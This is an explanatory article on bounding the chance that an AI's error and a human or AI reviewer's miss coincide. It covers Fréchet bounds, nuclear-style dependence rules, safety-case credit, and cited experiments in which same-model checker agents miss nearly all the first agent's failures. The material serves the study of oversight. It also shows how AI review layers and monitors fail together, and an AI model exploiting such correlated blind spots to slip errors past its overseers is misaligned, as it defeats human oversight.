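# Conservative bounds on combined human and AI failure when their dependence is unknown

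## AI errors, reviewer misses and the chance of both

Human review is a common safeguard on AI systems. An AI produces an output, such as a diagnosis, a piece of code or a recommendation on a legal claim, and a person approves or corrects it before anyone acts on it. Harm gets through when the AI makes an error and the reviewer misses it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats human oversight as a deliberate layer of an AI system's safety infrastructure, wrapped around the layer in which the AI does its task. The safety of the whole arrangement depends on how often both layers fail together. That depends on how often each fails and on whether they tend to fail in the same cases.

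A default judgment is a ruling against a party who never responded to the claim, and a court has to check several legal requirements before granting one. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports on people who checked these requirements with and without recommendations from an AI tool. People working without the tool did worse than the tool on every requirement, which is a good reason to use it. People working with it caught most of its mistakes but accepted some.

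### Two events and three rates

Event A occurs when the AI's output contains an error that matters, such as a wrong dose. A misspelt name in a summary usually doesn't count. The AI error rate, p_A, is the share of cases in which A occurs.

H is the event that the reviewer would have missed an error in a case if one had been present. It is defined for every case, including the many in which the AI was right. The reviewer miss rate, p_H, is the share of all cases in which H holds. If H meant that the reviewer let an actual error through, it could occur only when A did, and nobody could measure the reviewer separately from the AI.

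The reviewer's miss rate, p_H, can be measured even when it is hypothetical. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which sets out conditions for effective human review, proposes periodically testing the reviewer's unaided catch rate on seeded faults, meaning errors that testers plant on purpose. If a reviewer finds 90 of 100 planted errors, p_H is about 0.10. Testers may plant errors that are easier to spot than the ones the AI makes, in which case this estimate would be too low.

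The third rate is the conditional miss rate, m, also written P(H given A). It is the share of the AI's actual errors that the reviewer lets through. With it, the joint failure probability, the chance that the AI errs and the reviewer misses the error, follows at once:

joint failure probability = p_A × m

The chance that both the AI and the reviewer fail equals the AI's error rate multiplied by the share of those errors the reviewer misses. This is an identity, so it holds however the two failures are related. If the AI errs in 2% of cases and the reviewer misses half of those errors, harm gets through in 1% of cases.

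Analysts often have p_H rather than m, so the obvious step is to multiply p_A by p_H instead. This independence product equals the joint failure probability only if m equals p_H, meaning that the reviewer is exactly as likely to miss an error where the AI has made one as anywhere else. *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004) states the general rule that two events are independent only when the chance of both equals the product of their separate chances.

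### A running example

Suppose, for illustration, that an AI has an error rate of p_A = 0.02 and its reviewer has a miss rate of p_H = 0.10. If the two failures were independent, both would occur with probability 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002, or 20 harmful outputs in 10,000 cases. If their dependence is unknown, the probability could be anywhere from 0 to 0.02, because the same two rates are possible whether the reviewer catches all of the AI's errors or none of them.

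| Out of 10,000 cases | m = 0.10 | m = 0.50 | m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI errs, reviewer misses it | 20 | 100 | 200 |
| AI errs, reviewer catches it | 180 | 100 | 0 |
| AI is right, reviewer would have missed an error | 980 | 900 | 800 |
| AI is right, reviewer would have caught an error | 8,820 | 8,900 | 9,000 |

In all three columns, the AI errs 200 times and the reviewer would miss an error in 1,000 cases. Testing the AI alone and the reviewer alone would therefore give the same results in each column, although the harm differs tenfold.

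p_H also changes little when m does, because it is an average over all cases and the AI is right in 98% of them. Suppose the reviewer would miss 10% of errors in those cases but misses 50% of the errors the AI actually makes. Then p_H is 0.98 × 0.10 + 0.02 × 0.50 = 0.108. A careful test on a representative sample would give a miss rate of about 11%, although the relevant rate is 50%.

### The product in use

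Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, multiplies the miss rates in this way to challenge a laboratory-safety benchmark whose creators judged AI models unsafe because they identified fewer than 70% of hazards. Radpour argues that the AI works alongside a person, and that the pair fails only when both miss the same hazard. If the person spots 80% of hazards and the AI spots 70%, Radpour's joint failure probability is 0.20 × 0.30, or 6%. If the person is tired on a night shift and spots half, it is 15%.

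The point about judging the pair is good, but the arithmetic leaves out dependence between their errors. If the AI misses every hazard that the person misses, the 6% becomes 20%, the person's own miss rate, and the AI adds nothing. Radpour does say that correlated errors are the most dangerous case, such as when people uncritically accept a wrong output, but holds that an AI in an advisory or audit role mostly avoids them, and the table depends on that claim.

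Research on people working with AI commonly assumes some form of independence, as *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) notes while making such an assumption itself. The same paper acknowledges that when the human and the AI share systematic weaknesses, the mathematics needs extra parameters for the dependence. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) links a standard version of the assumption to an idealised setting in which neither party can see the other's output, whereas a reviewer's job is to look at the AI's output.

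Multiplying the human and AI error rates can give a figure well below the rate at which both are wrong, even when people never see the AI's answer and so cannot defer to it. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, gave 3,957 test items, most of them judgements of the kind that AI oversight calls for, to committees of three people and to Anthropic's Sonnet model. Working without AI help, the committees were wrong on 37.5% of items and the model on 34.7%. The product of those rates is 13%, but both were wrong on 22% of items, because the committees failed on 63.3% of the items that the model got wrong. Shi and colleagues call this gap of 9 percentage points the excess joint error, which is p_A × (m − p_H) in the present notation. The committees answered questions rather than reviewing answers, and the researchers had picked tasks on which both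 people and the model often fail, so these percentages are little guide to a system with a 2% error rate.

Researchers often report dependence as a correlation, which runs from 0 for unrelated events up towards 1, and here small numbers mislead. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) compared people and AI models at spotting synthetic legal evidence on 999 images and found that human correctness correlated only weakly with that of any single model, at 0.26 to 0.34. Ferson and colleagues give a formula that turns a correlation r between two events into the chance of both:

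joint probability = p_A × p_H + r × √(p_A(1 − p_A) × p_H(1 − p_H))

With the running example's rates the square root comes to 0.042. A correlation of 0.3 then gives 0.002 + 0.3 × 0.042, or about 0.0146, seven times the independence product. The reviewer would be missing 73% of the AI's errors. Correlations measured on one task don't carry over to another with different error rates, so this is no forecast for any real reviewer. But when errors are rare, a correlation that sounds negligible can wipe out most of the benefit of review. (The largest correlation that these two rates allow is about 0.43.)

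### Credit in a safety argument

The chance that the AI errs and the reviewer misses it matters most when somebody has to defend a decision to use the system. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) takes its definition from a UK defence standard, which ties the claim to "a specific application in a specific operating environment". Safety cases began in the British nuclear industry in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire, and spread to other hazardous industries, often after their own disasters. Habli and colleagues observe that when machines have taken over part of a critical task, designs have typically relied on human oversight as a central protection.

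In such an argument, the credit for the review is the factor by which the review is estimated to reduce risk. Since the risk is p_A without review and p_A × m with it, the credit is always 1/m. In the running example, harm would occur in 2% of cases without a reviewer, so a joint failure probability of 0.002 implies a credit of 10. That requires the reviewer to miss only one in ten of the AI's own errors. If m is really 0.5, the review reduces risk only by a factor of 2. The result of a seeded-fault test supports a credit of 10 only on the further assumption that m equals p_H.

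### What "conservative" means

When safety analysts don't know a failure probability, they try to use a conservative estimate, meaning one that is not lower than the true probability. In the running example, 0.002 is conservative when m is 0.10 or less, and 0.02 is conservative for any m.

The word "conservative" has a looser professional use. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's glossary of risk terms describes a conservative analysis as one whose assumptions are meant to give a less favourable outcome than the expected one. A bounding analysis is the extreme case, with assumptions that make the impact on risk as bad as possible. The glossary's example is a human error probability, the estimated chance that a person fails at a defined task. A conservative analyst sets it to a value that it is unlikely to exceed, while a bounding analyst sets it to 1.0.

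Overestimating each failure rate separately doesn't guarantee a conservative estimate of the chance that both the AI and the reviewer fail. Suppose an analyst raises p_A from 0.02 to 0.03 and p_H from 0.10 to 0.20 in the running example. The product rises from 0.002 to 0.006, but if m is 0.5, the true value is 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01, so the estimate is still too low.

Overestimating the chance that both fail is also a problem. An analyst who always reports 0.02 gives the reviewer no credit for catching errors, and so cannot tell a good review process from one that approves everything.

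### Why the dependence is usually unknown

Measuring m directly would remove the need to know the dependence, and sometimes a combined process can be tested as a whole. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes a safety case for reviewing tenders with one AI and one human evaluator in place of two humans. The pair's observed inconsistency rate was 2.8%, which supported a claim, with 95% confidence, that the rate was below a preset limit of 5%. However, inconsistency differs from joint failure, and 5% is a generous limit. Safety arguments concern lower rates, which take far more test cases to measure directly.

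In the running example, a tester needs about 5,000 reviewed cases to collect 100 genuine AI errors. If m is 0.10, the reviewer misses about ten of those errors, and ten misses out of 100 is compatible with a true m of roughly 5% to 18%. The credit could then be a factor of 20 or a factor of less than 6. If the AI improves until it errs in 1 case in 5,000, the same test needs half a million cases. Someone also has to establish the right answer in each case, more reliably than the reviewer being tested. Planting errors avoids the shortage, but planted errors are not the AI's own, so the test measures p_H and does not improve the estimate of m.

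Ferson and colleagues say that even analysts who understand the importance of dependence sometimes ignore it because they lack data, which amounts to assuming independence. The alternative is a convention, a fixed rule that gives a number or a range without evidence of how the failures depend on each other.

Fréchet bounds are the lowest and highest joint probabilities possible given only the two separate rates. Complete dependence is the assumption that the second failure is certain if the first happens, which sets m to 1. It is the top of the five-level scale that Yang and Park, in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, describe for the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, a method for estimating how often people fail at tasks. A cap on credit is a fixed limit on the risk reduction that an analyst may claim for a human action. A beta factor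 is the assumed share of a component's failures whose cause also makes its partner fail, as when bad fuel stops two backup generators at once. A floor is the lowest calculated failure probability that an analyst may claim. With a floor of 0.005, an analyst who multiplied 0.02 by 0.10 would have to report 0.005 instead of 0.002, and the answer would be conservative as long as m was no more than 0.25.

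## Fréchet bounds on the chance that both fail

Given only p_A and p_H, the chance that the AI errs and the reviewer misses the error must lie within these limits:

max(0, p_A + p_H − 1) ≤ joint failure probability ≤ min(p_A, p_H)

The chance that both fail is at most the smaller of the two failure rates. It is at least the sum of the two rates minus 1, or zero if that is negative. These limits hold however the two failures depend on each other, so an analyst who uses them doesn't need to justify an assumption about dependence.

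### Where the limits come from

The AI errs in every joint failure, so there can't be more joint failures than AI errors. There also can't be more joint failures than cases in which the reviewer would miss an error.

The chance that at least one of the two fails is p_A + p_H minus the joint failure probability, because adding p_A to p_H counts the joint failures twice. This chance cannot exceed 1, so the joint failure probability must be at least p_A + p_H − 1. For example, if an AI erred in 70% of cases and its reviewer would miss errors in 60%, both would fail in at least 30% of cases. At the failure rates that safety arguments deal with, p_A + p_H is far below 1, so the lower limit is zero.

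Both limits can actually occur. In the best possible arrangement of the running example's 10,000 cases, the reviewer catches every error that the AI makes:

| Best case | Reviewer would miss an error | Reviewer would catch an error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI errs | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| AI is right | 1,000 | 8,800 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

The worst arrangement is the m = 1 column of the earlier table, in which all 200 AI errors fall among the 1,000 cases where the reviewer would miss an error. Both arrangements have the same totals, so the limits are sharp, meaning that nobody can tighten them using separate tests of the AI and the reviewer.

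Ferson and colleagues report that in 1854 the mathematician George Boole knew the limits on the probability that two events both occur. In 1935 Maurice Fréchet proved that these limits hold for every possible dependence between the events, and that no tighter limits are possible without information about that dependence. Ferson and colleagues also cite a 1986 book by Theodore Hailperin, which reviews how to calculate with probabilities known only as ranges.

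### What credit the reviewer gets

In the running example, the joint failure probability lies between 0 and 0.02. The upper limit is the AI's own error rate, which is also the risk without any review. An analyst who reports this limit therefore claims a credit of 1, meaning no reduction in risk from review. The reviewer's miss rate doesn't affect the limit, which would stay at 0.02 even if training cut the miss rate from 10% to 3%.

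The answer is different when the AI is the weaker of the two. Suppose the AI errs in 20% of cases and the reviewer would miss an error in 5%. Out of 10,000 cases the AI makes 2,000 errors, but there are only 500 cases in which the reviewer would let one through. Even if all 500 fall among the AI's errors, the reviewer catches the other 1,500. The upper limit is 0.05, and the credit is at least 4. (This supposes that the 5% still holds once the reviewer is looking at AI output.)

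In general, the guaranteed credit is p_A divided by p_H when p_A is the larger, and 1 otherwise. If the reviewer's error rate stays at 5% and the AI's falls from 20% to 10%, the guaranteed credit falls from 4 to 2. When the AI's error rate reaches 5%, the credit is 1, so the reviewer is no longer guaranteed to reduce harm. The upper limit on harm is 0.05 throughout, and improving the AI doesn't lower it until the AI's error rate falls below the reviewer's.

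The upper limit is also far above the independence product. Its pessimism factor, the limit divided by that product, is 10 in the running example and 5 in the other.

### Whether failures ever come near the upper limit

A natural objection is that the worst case is unrealistic, since no sensible reviewer misses every error. Shi and colleagues' results give this some support, because the committees and the AI model they tested were wrong together on 22% of items, well below the maximum of 34.7% that their separate error rates allowed.

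Pairs of AI agents can come much closer. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task in steps, often handing its work to another agent. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, ran 18,000 retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy or screening a transaction against a watchlist. One agent did its part and handed over to a second, and fixed code scored each as passing or failing. The first agent always ran on the same Mistral model. The second ran on that model in a third of the tasks, on a smaller Mistral model in another third, and on a different company's model in the rest.

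| Second agent's model | First agent fails | Second agent fails | Independence product | Both fail | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 39.4% | 37.2% | 14.6% | 36.3% | 37.2% |
| Smaller model, same company | 39.3% | 50.8% | 19.9% | 38.2% | 39.3% |
| Different company | 37.9% | 36.9% | 14.0% | 33.1% | 36.9% |

When both agents ran on the same model, they failed together in 36.3% of tasks, less than one percentage point below the highest rate possible given their individual failure rates. Multiplying those individual rates, assuming independence, gives 14.6%.

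Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that using a different model weakens the association between failures, and their preferred statistic, the odds ratio, supports this. The odds ratio separates how often an agent fails from how far its failures coincide with its partner's. But anyone relying on the second agent as a check needs the conditional miss rate, which is less encouraging. The second agent failed 92% of the tasks that the first one failed when the models were the same, and 87% when they came from different companies. With the smaller Mistral model, it failed 97%, because that model failed half of all tasks anyway. Replacing a checker with a weaker but less similar one made the pair slightly worse.

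Some of this overlap may come from the handoff, since the second agent worked from the first one's output and errors there could make it fail too. Bhardwaj and colleagues also ran smaller tests in which the agents did the same task without seeing each other's output. Agents sharing a model still failed together more often than mixed pairs did, so the handoff can't explain all of the overlap.

One side experiment has failure rates closer to those in the running example. Its first agent ran on Grok 4.5, a stronger model from xAI, and its second on the usual Mistral model. In 1,901 scored tasks, the first agent failed 33 times (1.7%) and the second 113 times (5.9%). The second agent also failed on all 33 tasks that the first failed, so the joint failure rate equaled the upper limit, about 17 times the product expected under independence. Thirty-three failures are too few to show that this always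 happens, and Bhardwaj and colleagues do not claim that it does. But the result makes it unlikely that the second agent would catch as many as one in ten of the first agent's failures.

The experiment paired AI agents with other AI agents and had no human reviewers. People do not share a model's training, so the 36.3% is not an estimate of what a human reviewer would miss. The experiment also ran on a single day, and the same people wrote both the rules the agents had to follow and the code that scored them. It does show that the upper limit matters in practice, because working systems came within a percentage point of it, and testing the two agents separately would not have revealed this.

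### Three safeguards, and systems where any failure is enough

The Fréchet bounds extend to any number of events. The chance that n events all happen is at most the smallest of their rates and at least the sum of their rates minus (n − 1), or zero if that is negative. Suppose a system has three safeguards that each fail in 10% of cases, and harm gets through only if all three fail. Multiplying the three rates gives 0.001, but this assumes the failures are independent. Without that assumption, the chance that all three fail could be anywhere from 0 to 0.1.

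However many safeguards there are, adding another lowers the upper limit only if the new one fails less often than the best one already in place. In the running example, a second reviewer who also misses 10% of errors would lower the independence product from 0.002 to 0.0002 but leave the upper limit at 0.02. The chance of joint failure reaches that limit when every error the AI misses also gets past both reviewers. This could happen with forged documents, since one good enough to fool the AI may well fool everyone who reads it afterwards.

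Other systems cause harm when any one part fails. Suppose an AI reads a dose from a prescription and a person then types it into a pump. The AI errs in 2% of cases and the person in 10%, and nobody checks either. The chance that at least one errs is the sum of the two rates minus the chance that both do. It is highest, at 0.12, when the errors never coincide, and lowest, at 0.10, when every AI error falls on a case the person would have got wrong anyway. If the errors are independent, it is 1 − 0.98 × 0.90 = 0.118.

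For such a system, not knowing the dependence hardly matters. Its chance of failure must lie between 0.10 and 0.12, whereas the same two rates allow the chance of both failing to be anywhere from 0 to 0.02. Independence is also close to the worst case, because when the rates are small, joint failures under independence are so rare that subtracting them from the sum of the rates changes almost nothing.

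The cautious assumption about dependence therefore varies with how the parts of a system are arranged. If failures tend to coincide, a review protects less than the product of the failure rates suggests, but a chain of unchecked steps is somewhat safer than it would be if failures were independent. Complete dependence gives the highest probability of failure for the review and the lowest for the chain. Safety analysts often draw fault trees, which are diagrams that break a system's failure down into combinations of smaller failures. Most fault trees contain both arrangements, so an analyst who applies one assumption about dependence to the whole tree will be conservative in some branches and optimistic in others.

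### When the rates are uncertain

Analysts rarely know p_A and p_H exactly. Suppose they know only from tests that the AI errs in 1% to 3% of cases and that the reviewer's miss rate is between 5% and 18%, roughly the range that ten misses in 100 planted errors would support. Putting the lowest rates into the lower limit and the highest rates into the upper limit gives a joint failure probability between 0 and 0.03.

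The independence product ranges from 0.0005 to 0.0054 on the same data, mostly because the reviewer's rate is so uncertain. That uncertainty does not affect the upper limit, which depends only on the highest plausible value of p_A as long as p_H is larger. A team that relies on this limit alone therefore gains nothing from more tests of the reviewer and should instead measure how often the AI errs.

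Ferson and colleagues work through an example at the much lower rates common in engineering. One event has a probability between 0.0015 and 0.0025, and another between 0.00025 and 0.00035. If the events are independent, the chance of both is between 0.000000375 and 0.000000875, so the uncertainty in the rates changes the answer by a factor of about two. Without assuming independence, the chance could be anywhere up to 0.00035, which is 400 times the highest value under independence. An analyst who puts ranges on the rates and then multiplies them therefore ignores the larger source of uncertainty, which is how the events depend on each other.

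Ferson and colleagues describe how calculating with ranges can give a wider answer than necessary. The chance that at least one of two independent events occurs is a + b − ab, which equals 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). If a and b both lie between 0.1 and 0.3, working through the first formula step by step gives 0.11 to 0.59, while the second gives 0.19 to 0.51. The first range contains the correct one but is too wide, because a and b each appear twice in the formula and the calculation lets a be high in one place and low in the other at the same time. Rewriting a formula so that each uncertain rate appears only once avoids this problem.

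### What partial knowledge adds

Sometimes an analyst knows the direction of the dependence between two failures but not its strength. If hard cases are hard for both the AI and the reviewer, the reviewer is more likely to fail on cases where the AI has failed than on other cases. Ferson and colleagues show that the lower limit then rises to the independence product and the upper limit does not change. In the running example, the range becomes 0.002 to 0.02. Because the upper limit is the same, knowing the direction does not help justify credit for the review. The independence product is now the best case, so it is not a conservative estimate.

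Negative dependence lowers the chance that both fail. If the reviewer were especially good at catching the kinds of error the AI makes, perhaps because of training on the AI's past mistakes, the range would be 0 to 0.002, and the product would be a conservative estimate. But the analyst needs evidence that the training had this effect, not just a plausible story.

The most useful partial knowledge is a limit on the conditional miss rate, which is the share of the AI's errors that the reviewer lets through. If evidence supports a limit of c, the joint failure probability is at most c × p_A. In the running example, a limit of 0.5 lowers the upper bound from 0.02 to 0.01, and a limit of 0.18 lowers it to 0.0036. The credit is then at least 1/c, which is 2 for the first limit and about 5.6 for the second. If an analyst can justify both c = 0.18 and positive dependence, the joint failure probability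 is between 0.002 and 0.0036, a range narrow enough for planning.

The limit c is hard to support because a value of 0.18 requires about 100 AI errors, and therefore thousands of reviewed cases. A rougher limit is still useful and takes fewer cases. If a reviewer catches 15 of the first 20 AI errors, c = 0.5 is already a reasonable claim.

Knowing the correlation between the failures would be better still, because the formula given earlier turns it into an exact joint probability. The Fréchet bounds then show whether the correlation is possible. In the running example, an analyst who borrows a correlation of 0.5 from another study gets a joint failure probability of 0.023, which is impossible because it would mean more missed errors than errors. Ferson and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which two events with probabilities 0.29 and 0.22 and an assumed correlation of −1 produce a negative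 joint probability.

Correlation between events also has more than one definition. Ferson and colleagues calculate the chance that the same two events both occur when the correlation is 0.2. The usual formula gives 0.101, and a formula from a family of dependence models named after the mathematician Frank gives 0.0695. Both answers lie within the Fréchet range of 0 to 0.22, so an analyst can't use the bounds to determine which one is right. Anyone who takes a correlation from a published study has to find out how it was defined.

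### Using measured overlaps

With three or more safeguards, testers may have measured only some of the overlaps. They may know how often each pair fails together, for example, without having run all three on the same cases. An analyst can then use a linear program to find the lowest and highest possible chance that all three fail. A linear program is a calculation that finds the smallest or largest value of a quantity when all the constraints on it are simple sums. The unknowns here are the probabilities of the eight possible patterns of failure, from "none fails" to "all fail". Bhardwaj and colleagues credit the idea to Boole's 1854 book and a 1965 paper by Hailperin.

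A small program can be solved by hand. Take the three safeguards that each fail in 10% of cases, or 100 in 1,000, and suppose tests show that each pair fails together in 60 of those 1,000. Let t be the number of cases in which all three fail.

For any pair, there are 60 − t cases in which those two fail and the third does not. This count can't be negative, so t is at most 60.

Each safeguard fails 100 times. In t of these cases all three fail, and for each of the other two safeguards there are 60 − t cases where only that one fails with it. Each safeguard therefore fails alone in 100 − t − 2 × (60 − t) = t − 20 cases. This number can't be negative either, so t is at least 20.

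The cases in which nothing fails number 880 − t, which causes no trouble. Both extremes are possible:

| Out of 1,000 cases | Lowest overlap | Highest overlap |
|---|---|---|
| All three fail | 20 | 60 |
| Exactly two fail | 120 | 0 |
| Exactly one fails | 0 | 120 |
| None fails | 860 | 820 |

The chance that all three fail is between 0.02 and 0.06. The individual rates alone allowed anything from 0 to 0.1, so the pair data narrow the range at both ends. Multiplying the individual rates, as if the failures were independent, gives 0.001, which is at least 20 times too low.

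With one AI and one reviewer, this method adds nothing, because the only overlap to measure is the one the analyst wants to know. It becomes useful with a second reviewer. Suppose the AI errs in 2% of cases, each reviewer misses 10% of errors, and both miss the same error only 1% of the time in a test with planted errors. If that 1% rate holds across all cases, the chance that the AI errs and both reviewers miss it can't exceed 1%. The analyst can then claim a credit of 2 without collecting any genuine AI errors. Either reviewer alone would have supported no credit, because a 10% miss rate is higher than the AI's 2% error rate.

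### A published calculation that goes wrong

Mistakes with these bounds are easy to make, and a recent position paper contains one. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue that AI agents need three separate layers of safety checks. Their example is a care robot that plans its work with a language model. One layer checks the plan against the user's instructions and the rules, another checks that the robot is allowed to work in its surroundings, and the last controls its movements. The robot counts as unsafe if any one layer fails.

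The paper uses example success rates of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92 for the layers, so their failure rates are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.08. The chance that at least one layer fails is highest when failures never coincide. It is then the sum of the failure rates, 0.23, so the robot is safe with probability at least 0.77. The paper calculates this bound correctly, and also the probability of 0.787 that it gets by assuming independence. The independence figure is close to the lower bound, as it should be for a system of this kind.

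The paper then supposes that each pair of layers fails together in 2% of cases. It adds back the three overlaps to get 0.77 + 0.06 = 0.83, which it presents as a better lower limit. But this sum counts the cases in which all three layers fail once too often, so the true figure is 0.83 minus their probability, which makes 0.83 an upper limit. The paper's own exact calculation, which includes a 0.4% chance that all three fail, gives 0.826.

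All three layers can't fail together more often than any two of them do, so the chance that all three fail is at most 0.02. The probability that the robot is safe therefore lies between 0.81 and 0.83, which makes 0.81 the correct lower limit. An error of two percentage points is harmless in an invented example, but in a real safety case the same mistake would make the most favourable possible value look like a guaranteed minimum.

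Another figure in the paper, 0.857, falls outside the range. Bensalem and colleagues reach it by multiplying conditional success rates, which is a valid method, but they assume that the second layer succeeds in 94% of the cases where the first does. With the rates they chose, that requires both layers to fail in 4.3% of cases, whereas they had set that rate at 2%. Each number looks reasonable alone, but no robot could have all of them. A linear program detects this sort of inconsistency because it has no solution when its inputs contradict each other.

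### Lower limits from real data

Measured rates come from a limited number of cases, so an analyst has to allow for chance as well as unknown dependence. Bhardwaj and colleagues put a confidence interval around each measured rate, widened so that all the intervals hold together with 95% confidence. They then use the linear program to search every joint distribution that fits inside the intervals. The lowest result is a lower bound that the analyst can certify without assuming anything about dependence. The method does assume that the tasks are independent of one another, and they found little sign of a problem with that assumption.

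They applied the method to a separate test in which four agents, all running on the same model, worked on 717 tasks. From the agents' individual success rates and the rates at which each of the six pairs succeeded together, they certified a floor of 0.2455 on the chance that all four succeed. Adding the joint success rates for the four groups of three raised the floor to 0.4116. The observed rate was 0.533.

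Most of the remaining gap comes from the allowance for sampling error. If the measured rates were exact, the pair data would confine the answer to between 0.508 and 0.557, and the triple data to between 0.527 and 0.534. Bounds without assumptions can therefore be very tight with enough measured overlaps, but certifying what they imply takes a lot of data.

Individual success rates alone often give no useful guarantee of joint success. Bhardwaj and colleagues note that if four agents each succeed 75% of the time, the guaranteed minimum chance that all four succeed is zero, since their failures could be spread so that every task has one agent that fails. If the agents failed independently, the chance would be 0.32.

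All four agents had worked on every one of the 717 tasks, so the researchers could simply count how often all four succeeded. A standard confidence limit based on that count would be about 0.50, higher than either certified floor. Bhardwaj and colleagues recommend this direct method whenever the whole system has run from end to end. The linear program is for cases where it hasn't, for example when testers have tried the components only in pairs or threes.

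### The risk in fitting a model

A statistician might prefer to fill the gaps in the data with a model of dependence. A common model assumes that one hidden factor, such as task difficulty, pushes all the components towards failure together. The analyst estimates the strength of that factor from the pair data and uses the model to calculate a single figure for the chance that all the components succeed. A confidence interval around this figure is usually much narrower than the Fréchet range.

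Bhardwaj and colleagues argue that such an interval can give false confidence. They take three components that each succeed 60% of the time, with each pair succeeding together 46.5% of the time. Under the hidden-factor model, all three succeed together 39.2% of the time. But the linear program allows anything from 33.0% to 46.5%, and they construct a distribution with the same individual and pair rates in which all three succeed only 33.0% of the time. Testing the components singly or in pairs could not distinguish this distribution from the hidden-factor model's.

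They then simulated data from the second distribution, fitted the hidden-factor model and calculated a lower confidence limit that should have been at or below the true value in 95% of attempts. It was at or below the true value in 36% of attempts with 250 simulated tasks, and in only 1% with 2,000 tasks. More data made the method worse because the interval narrowed around the model's incorrect estimate. When the simulated data came from a hidden-factor model, the same limit held in 94% to 96% of attempts. The lower bound from the linear program held in all 1,600 simulated attempts.

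The researchers deliberately made the example a hard case for the model by choosing, from all the distributions that fit the pair data, the one with the lowest chance that all three succeed. The simulation does not show how often real systems look like that. Their own four agents did not. All four succeeded together 53.3% of the time, almost exactly in the middle of the 50.8% to 55.7% range that the pair data allowed.

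## Complete dependence as the default assumption

When dependence is unknown, nuclear safety analysts assume complete dependence between one human failure and the next, and they drop the assumption only for a stated reason. This is blunter than calculating a range. The rule comes from human reliability analysis, the part of a nuclear risk assessment that estimates how often operators fail at the actions an accident requires. It guards against multiplying failure probabilities as if the failures were independent, since operators who have misread the state of the reactor may fail at every action that follows.

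*Completion of EPRI Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms (CDFM) Methodology* (Thornsbury, Julius and colleagues, 2026) describes the traditional procedure. Analysts search a plant's risk model for cutsets, which are combinations of failures just sufficient to cause the accident, and treat all the human failures in a cutset as fully dependent unless they can justify a different assumption. This burden of proof goes back to the 1983 handbook for THERP, the method with the five-level scale mentioned earlier. THERP treats dependence between small steps as the rule, and an analyst who wants to assume independence has to argue for it (Whaley and Kelly, 2012, *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*).

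Assuming complete dependence can also save work. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)* (Kichline, Xing and Chang, 2021), written mainly for staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), lets analysts set the second failure's probability to 1 and recalculate the plant's risk. If the result doesn't change, nobody needs to study the dependence. The equivalent for human review is to ask whether the AI would be acceptable without a reviewer.

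### The five THERP levels

THERP's formulas start from N, the probability that the second action fails if the first does not affect it. For each level of dependence, they give the probability that the second action fails once the first has failed, which for a reviewer is the conditional miss rate. The table uses the running example, with N = p_H = 0.10 and an AI error rate of 0.02.

| Level | Formula | Conditional miss rate | Joint failure probability | Credit |
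|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.10 | 0.002 | 10 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 0.145 | 0.0029 | 6.9 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 0.229 | 0.0046 | 4.4 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 0.55 | 0.011 | 1.8 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.02 | 1 |

Yang and Park show that all five are the same formula with different weights:

conditional failure probability = a + (1 − a) × N

The result is a weighted average of N and certainty, where a is the weight on certainty. The value of a is 0 at the zero level, then 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 and 1 at the levels above it. An analyst who sets a = 1/2 in effect assumes that the second failure follows automatically half the time and that the reviewer otherwise performs as usual.

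The weight therefore limits how much a better reviewer can help. Even if N were zero, the conditional miss rate would be 0.05 at low dependence, 0.14 at moderate and 0.5 at high, so the credit could be at most 20, 7 and 2 respectively. Training that cuts the reviewer's miss rate from 10% to 3% lowers the conditional miss rate at high dependence only from 0.55 to 0.515.

Nobody documented a technical basis for these weights. Yang and Park report that the handbook recommended revising them once data became available, but that analysts have used them unchanged for more than forty years. In the running example, an analyst who moves a reviewer from "complete" to "high" dependence raises the claimed credit from 1 to 1.8 based on an assumed weight.

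### Complete dependence is not always the Fréchet limit

In the running example, complete dependence and the upper Fréchet bound both give a joint failure probability of 0.02. They agree whenever the first failure is rarer than the second. When the second is rarer, complete dependence gives the higher figure, because its result equals the first failure's probability regardless of N, the second failure's probability.

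Suppose an AI errs in 10% of cases and its reviewer would miss an error in 2%. Assuming complete dependence gives a probability of 0.1 that both fail, but this probability cannot exceed the reviewer's own failure rate of 0.02. High dependence also exceeds that limit, at 0.1 × (1 + 0.02)/2 = 0.051. Low and moderate dependence give 0.0069 and 0.016, which are below it.

*Human Failure Event Dependence* (Herberger and Boring, 2016) makes this objection with a first event of probability 0.7 and a second of 0.04. THERP's levels put the chance of both between 0.028 and 0.7, but it can't exceed 0.04. (The paper compares THERP's range for both events with a range for the second event given the first, 0 to 0.057. Its conclusion holds when both ranges are on the same scale.) The paper also shows that applying the formulas in both orders generally breaks the laws of probability. If the analyst in the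 AI example lists the reviewer's failure first, complete dependence gives 0.02 instead of 0.1, but the chance that both happen can't depend on the order. Except at zero dependence, the two orders agree only if the events are equally likely.

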